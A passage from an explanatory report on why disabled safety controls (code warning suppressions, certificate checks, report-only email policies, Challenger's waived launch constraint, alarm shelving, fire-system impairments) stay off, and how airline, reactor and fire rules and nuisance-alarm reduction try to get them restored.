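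A leftover suppression does no harm until the code around it changes, when it can start hiding new warnings. Hu and colleagues found 59 suppressions that later hid additional warnings, probably without anyone intending it. One comment at the top of a file originally covered three warnings and later hid 56 more, all hundreds of lines further down. Six of the 59 had not been hiding any warnings before they began to hide new ones. In 36 cases, the person who edited the file had not added the suppression. These are small numbers, and the method would have missed cases in which a new warning replaced an old one.

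Developers often restored warnings by accident. Of 23 changes that removed suppressions, nine did so as a side effect of other work, eight because the suppression no longer did anything, and only five because someone had fixed the underlying problem.

Few of these warnings concerned serious safety problems. More than a third of the 7,357 suppressions were about naming and style. About 10 per cent concerned bugs and errors that could appear at run time, and only 39, or 0.5 per cent, concerned security. Developers may treat a security warning differently from one about a long line of code, so the totals are not a reliable measure of how often they ignore dangerous faults.

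### Certificate checks that accept anything

When an app connects to a server, it should check the server's certificate, a digital document that proves the server's identity. Otherwise someone on the same network could impersonate the server and read or alter the traffic. The check often gets in the way during development, because a test server may not have a certificate the app recognises. A quick solution is to replace the check with code that accepts every certificate. If the programmer forgets to restore the check, the app goes out to the public without it.

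Broken certificate checks in Android apps are common and often last for years. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Okara*, tested 37,349 apps by operating them automatically, intercepting their connections and presenting false certificates. They found 8,374 apps (22 per cent) vulnerable. The vulnerable apps stayed that way for a median of more than 1,300 days, or over three and a half years. The sample included apps from Google Play and an independent store, so 22 per cent is not an estimate for Google Play alone.

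It is much harder to tell how many of these began as test settings, because an empty check looks the same in the finished app whether a programmer wrote it for a test, copied it from an online example or misunderstood how the check works. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a security analysis of robots and the software around them, describes a function in a Unitree robot's phone app that should confirm the server's name but returns "true" whatever the name is. Someone may have written it as a shortcut for testing, but the code doesn't show why it was written.

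Yang and colleagues traced 41 per cent of the vulnerabilities to libraries, ready-made components that app developers take from other people. One programmer's shortcut can therefore disable the certificate check in many apps whose developers never chose to disable it. Those developers are unlikely to notice, because their apps still connect normally to the right server and only a test with a false certificate reveals the fault.

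### Protections that report but never block

Some protections first run in a mode that only records what they would have blocked, so that their owners can find mistakes before anyone loses a legitimate message or a working web page. This is a sensible way to introduce a strict control, but the control blocks nothing until someone changes the mode.

A well-known example in email is DMARC, a system that helps stop criminals from forging a company's address. The owner of an internet domain publishes a policy asking receiving mail services to refuse messages that fail the checks ("reject"), treat them as suspicious ("quarantine") or take no action ("none"). Owners usually start with "none" and read the reports, because they may have forgotten about a newsletter service or payroll firm that sends mail in their name. Since February 2024, Google has required bulk senders to Gmail users to publish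 a DMARC policy, but it accepts "none", so a sender can comply indefinitely without asking anyone to block forged messages.

A website's content security policy tells the browser which sources of scripts and other content to trust, so that the browser can block code an attacker has inserted into the page. In report-only mode, the browser reports unapproved code but still runs it. This mode has no built-in end date.

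A count of domains or websites in reporting mode on one day would not show how many are stuck there, because it would include those whose owners started last week and are working through the reports as well as those whose owners stopped reading them years ago. Only the second group has a permanently disabled control. To separate the two, researchers would have to follow each policy from the day its owner published it and record when, if ever, the owner began to enforce it. Archives of websites and domain records hold many of the necessary dates. Policies still in reporting mode at the end of the study would be censored, like exclusions B, D and E.

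## Why does nobody turn the control back on?

Records of how long a control has been off seldom include the reason. Researchers who study accidents, memory and organisations offer six main explanations. Restoring a control may be more trouble than leaving it off. People may forget about it, or never notice that it is off. They may come to accept the risk, or daily pressure may shift their working habits away from the rules. So many people may share responsibility that none of them acts. These explanations overlap, but the cases and surveys fit some much better than others.

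### Unequal costs

A person who disables a control usually solves a problem they have that day. The alarm stops, the machine runs or the website comes back. Restoring the control takes work and may bring the original problem back. The benefit is a lower chance of an accident that might never have happened, or that might have hurt someone else.

Restoring a control also takes more knowledge than disabling it. An analyst can exclude the nightly backup from a detection rule knowing only that the backup set it off. Before removing that exclusion three years later, someone has to find out whether the backup still runs and whether anything else now depends on the exclusion. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that rules in the SigmaHQ collection that became narrower tended to do so repeatedly, while rules that became wider did so once.

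Costs also affect which problems get attention. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) quotes a manager on NASA's rocket booster project who spent far more time on parachutes than on the rubber seals whose failure later destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, while damage to the seals had no serious economic consequences until the accident.

The software figures support this explanation. Developers at Kubernetes and GitLab removed most of their old feature flags, which clutter the code they have to work on. Old exclusions bother nobody, and most exclusions stayed in place. At Guam, the FAA restored the low-altitude warning only 17 days after a crash made the danger of leaving it off obvious. But this explanation does not account for the silent alarms at Wang Fuk Court, where nobody seems to have gained anything from leaving them off.

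### How the backlog builds up

A small reluctance to restore controls can leave a large number of them off. On average, the number off at any time equals the number that staff disable each month multiplied by the average number of months each one stays off. (This is Little's law, from the mathematics of queues.) Suppose that staff at a plant disable five controls a month. Two weeks is about 0.46 months, so the two cases below compare an average stay of two weeks with one of three years:

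5 × 0.46 = 2.3 controls off

5 × 36 = 180 controls off

Staff disable controls equally often in both cases. The larger backlog also takes time to build up. If every control stayed off for exactly three years, the plant would have 60 off after one year and 180 after three.

Most plants probably fall between these cases, restoring many controls quickly and a few very slowly. Suppose 19 out of 20 controls come back after an average of two weeks and the other one stays off for five years. About 17 controls would then be off at any time, including 15 of the five-year cases. A manager could truthfully report that staff restore 95 per cent of controls promptly, even though the plant had more than seven times as many off as it would if staff restored them all that quickly.

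### Forgetting

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something later. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003), in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, studied how it fails among airline pilots. They read 1,299 incident reports, a random fifth of those that airline staff sent to a voluntary US reporting system in 2001. In 75 of them, a pilot's memory had failed. In 74 of those, the pilot forgot to do something they had intended to do, and the other involved misremembered information.

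The largest group, 27 of the 74, lacked a good prompt at the right moment. In 13 reports, the crew landed without clearance, nearly always because they had forgotten to switch their radio to the control tower. Approach controllers normally tell a crew to switch immediately. In the examples the researchers quote, the controller told the crew to switch later, so nothing prompted them when it was time to switch. Most crews noticed the mistake just after landing, when they went to change frequency again.

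When staff receive permission to bypass a control, they also learn that they must restore it, possibly days later. By then the repair is finished and the job feels complete, so they can easily forget this last step. Psychologists call this a post-completion error, and the usual example is leaving the original in the photocopier after collecting the copies. Interruptions make such lapses more likely. In one laboratory experiment, people often failed to return to an interrupted task, but they did better if they had a short pause or a reminder.

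Nowinski and colleagues say a good reminder must bring the particular task to mind and be hard to miss when the time comes. To remind themselves to turn off two fuel pumps, one crew started a clock that had no alarm, then became absorbed in a discussion about altitude. When one of them next looked, the tank had just reached zero. Like that clock, the end date on a paper permit helps only if someone happens to look at it.

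The pilots' lapses lasted minutes, and the sample includes only those that someone noticed and chose to report. Forgetting can explain why a control is not turned back on by the first date set for it, but it explains less well why the control is still off three years later, after many other people have had a chance to notice.

The clearest cases of forgetting in the earlier evidence are the suppression comments that programmers left in their code after fixing the problem. At Guam, people seem to have forgotten, or never known, that the setting was temporary. But nobody had forgotten the hose reels at Wang Fuk Court, where a clerk was preparing extensions months ahead. And some operators in German factories probably wanted their guards off.

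### Nothing looks different

A disabled fire alarm is as quiet as a working one until there is a fire. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) explains why extra layers of protection can make a disabled control even harder to notice. If a plant has several defences, breaching one has no immediate visible effect because the others still work. He argues that such defences are therefore likely to degenerate over time when cost pressure dominates. Workers also can't tell how much safety margin they have left, because that depends on which other defences their colleagues have already breached.

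This explains the accidental losses best. Some American households believed that all their smoke alarms worked until a visitor pressed the test button. For years, doctors in Boston did not notice that the thyroid alert was gone. But in several accidents, someone did notice. Evaluators recorded the inhibited warning at Guam two years before the crash, and a maintenance worker found the switches off at Wang Fuk Court a week before the fire. Showing people that a control is off helps only if one of them can restore it and expects to be required to.

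People may also take a long quiet period as evidence that the control was unnecessary. Suppose that a control has been off for 200 days without an accident, and that the risk p is the same every day and independent from one day to the next. The highest daily risk that is still reasonably compatible with this record is the one that would produce 200 quiet days only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.015

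Statisticians' rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the daily risk by dividing 3 by the number of days without an accident. After 200 such days the bound is 3/200, or 1.5 per cent, which would mean an accident about every 67 days on average. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the plant would need about 30,000 days without an accident, or 82 years.

The actual risk is far lower than 1.5 per cent a day, which would mean a disastrous fire in an ordinary tower block about every ten weeks. We know this from the records of many other buildings, and 200 quiet days in one building add almost nothing to that knowledge.

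### Challenger and the constraint that NASA kept waiving

Sometimes the people in charge know about a problem, discuss it regularly and carry on. Vaughan's idea of normalization of deviance, which writers on AI have since borrowed, came from her study of Challenger. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed.

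According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, neither NASA nor the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, originally expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When rings came back damaged from flights, the two organisations increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable. By 1984 they had calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and laboratory tests had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches gone, a margin of under 6 per cent.

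In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from a flight that April. The main ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had apparently never sealed. The backup ring had held, but it had eroded too.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's written definition, a constraint applied until staff had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on that flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights and for Challenger. Rings in the nozzle joints eroded on four of those six flights.

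Mulloy did have an engineering argument. The April joint had passed a leak test at 100 pounds per square inch, a pressure at which the protective putty could hide a ring that was not sealing. Later nozzle joints had to pass at 200, which would reveal such a ring. But the higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty, through which hot gas reached the rings. After the change, 88 per cent of flights had erosion or escaping gas in the nozzle joints.

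The constraint also nearly disappeared from the records. In December 1985, Marshall's director of engineering wanted to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem while his team was still trying to solve it. When the commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January, five days before the launch, staff at Marshall marked the problem as closed.

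Mulloy said that the closure was a mistake and that he had rejected Thiokol's request for it. He said the mistake was why the constraint was missing from the review before Challenger's flight. But the main review took place on 15 January, eight days before the closure, so the closure could not have caused the omission. At most, an earlier note that Thiokol had asked for closure could have caused it. The Presidential Commission found that the top two levels of shuttle management did not know about the constraint or the six waivers at the time.

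Enforcing the constraint might have grounded the shuttle and prevented the disaster, but the link is indirect because the constraint arose from damage to a nozzle joint. Challenger's leak was in a field joint, which connects two segments of the booster, and the record that tracked erosion in the field joints had no such constraint.

#### Mistake or misconduct?

Vaughan found that a waiver at NASA was a signed document recording an exception after an extra review. A launch constraint ensured that the review happened but did not necessarily stop the flight. The commission had treated the waivers as evidence that managers had disregarded a safety rule, and Vaughan shared that view at first but abandoned it after 13 months of research. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had alarmed the commission, appeared in the paperwork for parts all over the shuttle.

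Vaughan describes a cycle that repeated from launch to launch. Engineers found damage and treated it as a sign of danger, then analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. When the next flight succeeded, it became a precedent for accepting similar damage. Managers and engineers made these decisions together, under cost and schedule pressure that both groups considered normal. Higher-level reviews did not break the cycle, because a day-long technical argument had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time it reached the top.

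Vaughan is right that the waivers were open and recorded, at least within Marshall. But NASA's reporting rules required staff to take launch constraints to the next level of management, and the commission found that they had not. Marshall's definition of a launch constraint is also stricter than a requirement for an extra review. So the rules were not followed as fully as her account suggests, even if nobody meant to break them. Whichever account is right, the same manager could impose the constraint and waive it, and each safe return made the next waiver easier to justify.

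No shuttle had been lost in the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster, but by the rule of three that record was still consistent with a risk of about 12 per cent per flight. The records of ring damage on those flights gave a better warning. On the night before Challenger's launch, which took place at 36°F, managers and engineers compared only the flights with damaged rings and saw no clear effect of temperature. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

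#### Is "deviance" only a name for what went wrong?

Vaughan herself says that the NASA decisions that looked deviant to outsiders after the accident had seemed normal to insiders beforehand. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that no test could reproduce all the forces on a shuttle in flight, so engineers expected to find problems and learn from them. An organisation that stopped work at every anomaly would never fly. Accident investigations also cannot show how often accepting a risk is reasonable.

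Criticism is less open to the charge of hindsight when people departed from a standard they had already written down. NASA had calculated its limit of 0.090 inches before the ring lost 0.171 inches, so anyone could have identified the departure in the summer of 1985. At Guam, people could have used the 1995 evaluation in the same way. The Deepwater Horizon case is less clear-cut because the crew had sensible reasons to inhibit some detectors.

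Knowing about the problem does not seem enough to prevent it. In 2003, seven years after Vaughan published her book on Challenger, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia when foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and Vaughan says both accidents developed gradually as people misread early warning signs. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls a woman at a NASA lunch who burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

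### Drift under pressure

Rasmussen's account is about the pressures on people at work and, unlike Vaughan's, does not depend on what the group believes about the risk.

He pictures everyday work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company loses too much money; beyond the second, the workload becomes intolerable; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Managers push work away from the financial boundary, and workers push it away from the workload boundary by looking for ways to save effort. People also constantly try small variations in how they do the job. Together, these steady pressures and variations tend to move work towards the safety boundary, which is often the only one people can't see.

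Rasmussen concludes that two common remedies are weaker than they look. A safety campaign counters the drift only while it continues, and a wider margin may fail because people adapt and use it up. He recommends showing people where the boundary is and letting them practise working near it. A later computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift. This shows that these pressures are enough to cause drift in a model, but not that they caused it in a real plant.

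In *Friendly Fire*, Snook describes a related process he calls practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He examines a 1994 incident in which two American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Almost two years of investigation found no single culprit. Practical drift can happen without pressure to cut costs. People find a way of working that suits their own job, it causes no trouble, and the written rule gradually stops describing what they do.

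Rotterdam fits practical drift well, because the old switches suited the operators' work better than the written procedure did. The alumina plant, where staff put production first, fits Rasmussen's version. Guam fits neither, because staff disabled most of the warning area in a single step and then left it that way. The main weakness of both theories is that almost any gradual decline looks like drift in hindsight. They would be more convincing if someone measured the pressure on several sites and predicted which would lose their controls.

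### Divided responsibility

Rasmussen also describes how sensible decisions by separate people can combine into a disaster. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Different departments and companies had decided the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, berths and timetable. Each was trying to do its own job efficiently, and none could see how its choices affected the others' margin of safety.

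Of the earlier cases, Wang Fuk Court fits this explanation best. Several firms and the fire department were involved in the shutdown, and each could assume that someone else had checked.

Controls can stay off even when responsibility isn't divided. In a factory, one employer usually controls the machine, the guard and the operator, yet guards still stay bypassed. Concentrating responsibility can also be dangerous. Mulloy told the commission that he had ultimate responsibility for the boosters' readiness, and he used that authority to approve the exceptions to his own constraint. It should be clear who must restore a control, but someone else should decide whether it stays off longer.

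### Which remedy fits which cause?

A remedy for one cause can be useless against another.

| Why the control stays off | Remedy that fits | Remedy likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving it off is easier | Fix the nuisance, and make each extension take some effort | Reminding people who want it off |
| People forgot | A prompt that is hard to miss when restoration is due, or automatic restoration | Telling staff to be more careful |
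| Nobody can tell that it is off | A realistic test of the control and a list of everything that is off | Asking staff whether it works |
| The group has accepted the risk | Limits written in advance and a reviewer from outside the group | Another signature from inside the group |
| Work has drifted from the rules | A safe method that is quick enough to use, with a clearly marked limit | A short safety campaign |
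| Nobody is clearly responsible | One named owner who has the authority to restore it | Sending everyone another copy of the notice |

Asking the people who work with the control whether they knew it was off, and whether they want it back on, will narrow down the cause. If they did not know, someone probably forgot about it or nothing visibly showed that it was off. If they knew and wanted it back, they may have lacked the authority to restore it or assumed that was someone else's job. If they knew and preferred it off, reminders will achieve little until someone deals with their reasons. Several causes may be present at once, as at Wang Fuk Court. Clearer responsibility might have ended the renewals there, but only a test would have revealed the silent alarms.

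### Some controls deserve to stay off

People who prefer to leave a control off are sometimes right. The control may protect against a hazard that no longer exists, or cause more trouble than it prevents. A good test case is the American seat-belt interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts.

Federal rules put the interlock into most new cars of the 1974 model year. Drivers hated it because a wiring fault, or a bag of shopping or a dog on the passenger seat, could stop the car from starting. Many owners disconnected the device or buckled the belt permanently and sat on it. In October 1974, Congress prohibited regulators from requiring interlocks and limited the mandatory warning buzzer to eight seconds.

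The interlock could annoy owners on every journey but would save them only in a rare crash, and this imbalance explains their behaviour well. The other explanations add little. Owners remembered the device and could easily tell whether it was working. Congress made a single public decision, in its own name, less than two years after the first of these cars went on sale, so it had not slowly become used to the interlock's absence.

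That makes the interlock a retired control rather than a temporarily disabled one that nobody restored. Staff at Guam faced a similar complaint about nuisance alarms but left no document that a later reviewer could challenge. A workplace needs a way to retire a control openly. Without one, staff with good reasons to leave a control off will keep renewing its temporary bypass, and those renewals will hide the bypasses that do need attention.

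A decision made openly can still be a bad one. Belt use was higher in cars with the interlock than in older models, despite all the tampering, so ending it probably cost lives. Congress could have asked for a less irritating design, such as one that ignored shopping bags or let the driver move the car a short distance. Instead, it replaced the interlock with eight seconds of buzzing. Ten years later, in 1984, New York passed the first state law requiring drivers to wear seat belts.

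## Which operating rules get controls restored, and how well do they work?

Airlines, nuclear plants, chemical plants and building owners have rules for operating while a safety control is out of service. The strictest rules set a deadline for restoring the control and require operators to ground the aircraft or shut down the reactor if they miss it. Others require a substitute for the control but set no deadline. Finding out whether these rules get controls restored sooner is much harder than looking up what they require.

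### One broken part on an airliner

An airliner can normally fly only if all its certified equipment works. The exception is equipment on the airline's minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be out of order and the conditions for flying without each one. US airlines have used these lists since 1953, according to the FAA. The agency approves each airline's list, which can't be less strict than the master list for that type of aircraft. Equipment that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list has to work before take-off, so if an airline forgets to list an item and it breaks, the aircraft stays on the ground until the item is fixed.

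The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) sets out four repair categories. The table applies them to a fault that a pilot records at 10 am on 26 January.

| Category | Time allowed | Last day for the repair | Extension the airline can approve itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | Depends on the item | None |
| B | 3 days | 29 January | One, of up to 3 days |
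| C | 10 days | 5 February | One, of up to 10 days |
| D | 120 days | 26 May (25 May in a leap year) | None |

Suppose the broken item is the system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, and the airline's list puts it in category B. Maintenance staff carry out any procedure the list requires for it, such as disconnecting the system and making it safe. They put a placard in the cockpit so the next crew knows. The aircraft can leave once the dispatcher, who shares responsibility for the flight with the captain, has noted the fault on the flight's release and changed the route if part of it requires the system.

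The day of discovery does not count, so the three days start at the next midnight and end just before midnight on 29 January, 86 hours after the pilot recorded the fault. If the pilot had recorded it just after midnight that morning, the limit would have been nearly 96 hours.

If the replacement part is late, the airline can give itself one extension, to the end of 1 February, and should tell the FAA within 24 hours. Only the FAA can grant a further extension, and it can withdraw the airline's right to extend if the airline abuses that right. Without a further extension, the aircraft cannot carry passengers from 2 February until a mechanic has repaired, tested and signed off the system.

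Meanwhile, the airline's supervisors should review how many deferred repairs each aircraft has and know why any repair is delayed, for how long, and when it should be finished. The airline also needs a plan for getting parts and staff in place. These requirements address the usual problem of a control that is off with nobody working to restore it. The deadline also reverses the usual financial incentive, because the airline loses revenue if the aircraft is grounded for a part left broken.

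### Reactors that must shut down

Reactor licences in the United States include technical specifications, which list the equipment that has to work and what operators must do when it does not. Each action has a completion time, which NRC's *Completion Times* counts from the discovery of the problem. (That text covers a storage system for spent fuel, but reactors follow the same convention.)

The NRC's model limits for Westinghouse reactors, published in *Standard Technical Specifications* (2005), give a plant that loses one emergency diesel generator 72 hours to restore it. Operators must check the outside power supply within an hour and every eight hours after that. Within 24 hours they must also either confirm that the other generator does not have the same fault or test it. If the lost generator is still not restored after 72 hours, they have six hours to shut down the reactor and 36 hours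 to bring it to a cold, safe state.

Checking the other generator is a sensible defence against common-cause failures. A similar check at Wang Fuk Court would have found the dead alarms.

Even when each repair has its own time limit, overlapping failures can keep a requirement unmet indefinitely. A generator might fail just before a power line comes back, and another line might fail just before the generator returns. Each repair would be on time, but the plant would never have its full emergency supply. Older specifications prevented this with a second completion time, which limited the total time since the requirement was first unmet. The NRC's *Revision of AP1000 GTS Section 1.3, Completion Times* (2014) records that the agency approved removing these second limits in December 2005. Plants now have to prevent such chains through their own administrative controls. This is more flexible,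 but inspectors have to judge a procedure instead of checking a number.

Some plants can also calculate a longer limit. The NRC allows them to apply for risk-informed completion times, using a method from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association. Staff estimate how much the outage raises the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. The outage can continue until the added risk reaches 1 in 100,000:

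time allowed in years = 0.00001 / added yearly probability

If a broken pump adds 1 in 5,000 (0.0002) to the yearly probability, the plant has 0.05 years, or about 18 days. The method never allows more than 30 days, however small the added risk. If something else breaks in the meantime, staff must recalculate. Unlike a fixed 72-hour limit, this limit therefore reflects everything that is off at once, but its accuracy depends on the plant's risk model.

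### Bypasses and shelved alarms in process plants

IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems, leaves much more to the site, including the maximum time for each bypass. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes the clauses on equipment design, which require designers to minimise the need for bypasses while hazards are present and to protect bypass switches against unauthorised use, for example with key locks or passwords. Enforced time limits and a limit on how many bypasses can be active at once appear only in a note, as options designers can consider.

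If a plant limits bypasses to 24 hours but installs a switch that stays on until someone turns it off, the limit depends on operators remembering to do so. Instrumentation Tools recommends displaying and tracking every active bypass and auditing their use.

Automatic restoration can shut down the plant at once if the pressure reading is above the trip point when a bypass ends. Elliott, who works for Schneider Electric, says the company's software blocks the removal of a bypass in that situation. This avoids an unnecessary shutdown, but it also keeps the control off when a high reading may mean the plant needs it. A safer design would warn operators well before the bypass expires, so that they can check whether the reading is accurate.

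Alarms are restored more automatically. ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm systems, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, both cover shelving, which means temporarily hiding an alarm. Shelved alarms reappear after a preset time, and the control system must be able to list them all, according to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021). Staff who take an alarm out of service for repair must document the reason and any interim alarm. Each site decides many of the details in its alarm philosophy, a document that covers shelving, according to iTeh Standards' *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*.

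OPC Foundation's *ShelvedStateMachineType*, a specification for alarm software, has the operator set the timer's duration when shelving an alarm. The system can reject a duration that is too long, and it can also reject a request to restart the timer on an alarm that is already shelved. If the system restarts and cannot determine whether an alarm was shelved, it has to treat the alarm as active, which restores the control.

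But the maximum time is optional. The specification also allows "one-shot" shelving, which silences an alarm until its condition clears. If the site has not set a maximum, the timer starts at the longest duration the software can represent. An alarm stuck on because of a faulty sensor could then stay silent until someone remembers it.

Operators can also shelve the same alarm again each time it returns. With an eight-hour limit, shelving it three times a day would keep it silent all year. A list of currently shelved alarms would show only that the alarm is shelved for a few more hours, so supervisors also need a count of how often operators have shelved each alarm.

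### Fire protection without a last day

Under the National Fire Protection Association's rules for sprinklers and other water-based systems (reproduced by the City of Cleveland, 2022), the building owner must name an impairment coordinator. Before authorising a planned shutdown, the coordinator must determine its extent and expected duration, have the affected areas inspected, and notify the fire department and the insurer. The tools and materials for the work must already be on site, which should keep missing supplies from prolonging the shutdown.

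If sprinklers are off for more than 10 hours in a 24-hour period, the coordinator must arrange evacuation, a fire watch, a temporary water supply, or a programme to remove ignition sources and limit fuel. The threshold for fire alarms is four hours, according to ASHE (2020), an association of hospital engineers. A fire watch is one or more people assigned to look for fires and warn the occupants and the fire department.

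These rules count the total time a system is off in a day, so splitting the work into short shutdowns on the same day does not avoid them. In an example from The Joint Commission's *Notification/Fire Watch*, a hospital that turns off its sprinklers for eight hours and then for another three has passed the 10-hour limit. The total does not carry over from day to day, so a fire alarm that is off for three hours every night never reaches the four-hour threshold, although it is off for 1,095 hours a year, or about 46 days.

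When the work is finished, the coordinator must confirm that staff have tested the system, tell everyone who received the original notice, and remove the warning tag. The City of Syracuse's *Code Requirements* calls for these tags at the alarm panel, the control valves and the connections where firefighters attach their hoses. Fire commanders arriving at Wang Fuk Court did not have the information these tags provide.

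None of these rules sets a deadline for restoring the system. The US standards agency NIST, for example, tells its own staff to keep shutdowns as short as possible and make restoration a priority. The main pressure on owners to finish repairs is the cost of the substitute. At $30 an hour, keeping one person on watch around the clock costs about $5,000 a week. That gives owners a good reason to repair the system quickly, but also a reason to pretend that someone is watching.

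### How the rules compare

| | Who may authorise | Maximum time | Compensating measure | At expiry | Who checks restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline equipment list | The airline, for items on its FAA-approved list | 3, 10 or 120 days, or a limit for the item | Procedures written for each item | The aircraft may not fly | An authorised mechanic |
| Reactor technical specifications | Operators, within the licence | Set for each system; 72 hours for a generator in the model | Required actions, such as checking other supplies | Operators shut down the reactor | Operators, using prescribed tests |
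| IEC 61511 bypass | The site's own procedure decides | The site must state one | Required, with a hazard analysis | The site's own procedure decides | The site's own procedure decides |
| Timed alarm shelving | The operator | A preset time, usually chosen by the site | None in the timer itself | The alarm returns automatically | The software, which does not test the sensor |
| US fire-system impairment | The owner's impairment coordinator | None | A fire watch or another substitute after 4 or 10 hours | No expiry | The same coordinator |

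The airline and reactor rules are the strongest on paper because people outside the organisation set the limits, and missing a limit stops the work that earns money. Few other workplaces could copy them completely. Evacuating a block of flats because its sprinklers will be out for another week would be out of proportion to the risk if a good fire watch is in place. An outside limit on extensions would be much less disruptive than an evacuation, but the fire rules don't include one.

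### What is known about their effect

None of these standards and guides includes data on how much sooner it gets controls restored. The FAA's circular explains the repair categories in detail but gives no figures for how many repairs are late or how often airlines use their extensions. The process-industry standards and fire rules present bypass limits, shelving timers and fire watches as good practice but give no before-and-after figures.

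It would be difficult to measure how much the deadlines help, because all US airlines are subject to them and there is no comparable group without them. Airlines have an excellent safety record, but better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed to it.

Useful measurements are still possible. The FAA receives a notice whenever an airline extends a repair, and could publish extensions per 1,000 deferred repairs. It would also need to count faults that return within a few days, because a deadline may encourage hasty repairs. Reactor operators already report how long certain safety systems are unavailable. In buildings, the association's fire alarm code requires owners to keep a record of each impairment for a year after it is corrected, so a city could calculate how long shutdowns last. It should include shutdowns that haven't ended, as researchers do with feature flags that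 nobody has removed.

Most of the direct evidence is of people failing to follow the rules. FAA's *N 8900.625* (2022), a notice about equipment that airlines add to aircraft after certification, cites misapplication of the agency's own policy as part of its background. The notice covers items that airlines want on their lists but that nobody evaluated when the FAA approved the change to the aircraft. OSHA lists time limits on temporary changes as a common area of non-compliance. These findings show that people don't always follow written rules, but not what would have happened without the rules.

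### Do fewer nuisance alarms mean fewer disabled ones?

The best experimental evidence concerns smoke alarms. Mueller and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 761 households in King County, Washington, to receive one of two common types, ionization or photoelectric. Ionization alarms respond readily to the tiny particles from cooking, so cooking sets them off more often than photoelectric alarms, which detect smoke by the light it scatters.

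After nine months, 20 per cent of the ionization alarms did not work, compared with 5 per cent of the photoelectric ones. The most common reason for both types was a missing or disconnected battery. The difference persisted at 15 months, when ionization alarms were 2.7 times as likely to be missing or not working (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 4.1). On the nine-month figures, choosing photoelectric alarms, the less irritating type, kept one extra alarm working for about every seven installed.

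Households received one type of alarm or the other at random, so careless owners should have been about equally common in both groups. This is therefore much stronger evidence than a survey asking people why they removed a battery. An earlier study in Alaskan villages (Fazzini, Perkins and Grossman, 2000) found a similar pattern. After six months, residents had disconnected 19 per cent of ionization alarms but only 4 per cent of photoelectric ones.

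The King County trial measured whether alarms worked, not whether people survived fires. Ionization alarms tend to respond faster to flaming fires, and photoelectric alarms to smouldering ones. Response time therefore matters as well as nuisance alarms when choosing between them, but a slightly slower alarm is still better than one without a battery.

Hospitals and factories have shown that they can cut the number of alarms. At Boston Medical Center, Whalen and colleagues (2014) changed the default settings on heart monitors and reduced audible alarms by 89 per cent. In process plants, Siemens cites a study in which short delays before an alarm sounds or clears, together with other configuration changes, reduced the load on operators by 45 to 90 per cent. Neither figure measures how many alarms staff switched off before and after the changes. Given the smoke alarm trial, it is reasonable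 to expect that they switched off fewer afterwards, but a nurse may have other reasons to silence a monitor, and a change in settings can also remove a useful alarm.

Any gains may also fade. The automation society ISA warns that a good alarm system can deteriorate as sensors and process conditions change, or if nobody enforces a policy on changes. Its standard therefore includes continuing measurement and audits, and a count of disabled alarms would be easy to add to both.

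### How good rules turn into paperwork

#### Routine renewal

Wang Fuk Court showed what happens when extensions need no inspection. Some arithmetic shows why shortening the time limit is a weak remedy. If each authorisation lasts T days and staff renew it with probability r whenever it expires, the average shutdown lasts

T / (1 − r)

If each authorisation lasts 14 days and staff renew it 9 times in 10, the control stays off for an average of 140 days. Shortening each authorisation to seven days would halve that average only if staff were no more likely to renew. Allowing only one extension, after which someone must restore the control or stop the work, reduces the average to 14 × (1 + 0.9), or about 27 days. The FAA's rule for categories B and C is similar, except that an airline can ask the agency for more time.

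#### Clocks that never start

A time limit that begins when someone discovers a control is off doesn't help if nobody knows it is off. The dead Pentagon hotline, for example, would never have triggered one. Reactor rules partly solve this by requiring regular tests of important equipment, and the time limit begins when a test fails. A workplace that copies the time limits without the tests will only manage the bypasses it already knows about.

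#### Substitutes that exist only on paper

A fire watch can be reduced to signing an hourly log. City of Aurora's *Fire Watch Requirements* require the person to have a way to contact the fire department and no duty other than watching. Without the second requirement, a receptionist with a telephone might count as the watch for a 30-storey building. An inspector can check the watch by arriving at night and asking the watcher to show the route and raise the alarm. The paperwork looks the same whether or not the substitute is present, but in the earlier example of a control that is off for 90 days a year, an absent substitute raises the effective failure probability from 0.032 to 0.25.

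#### Everyday emergencies

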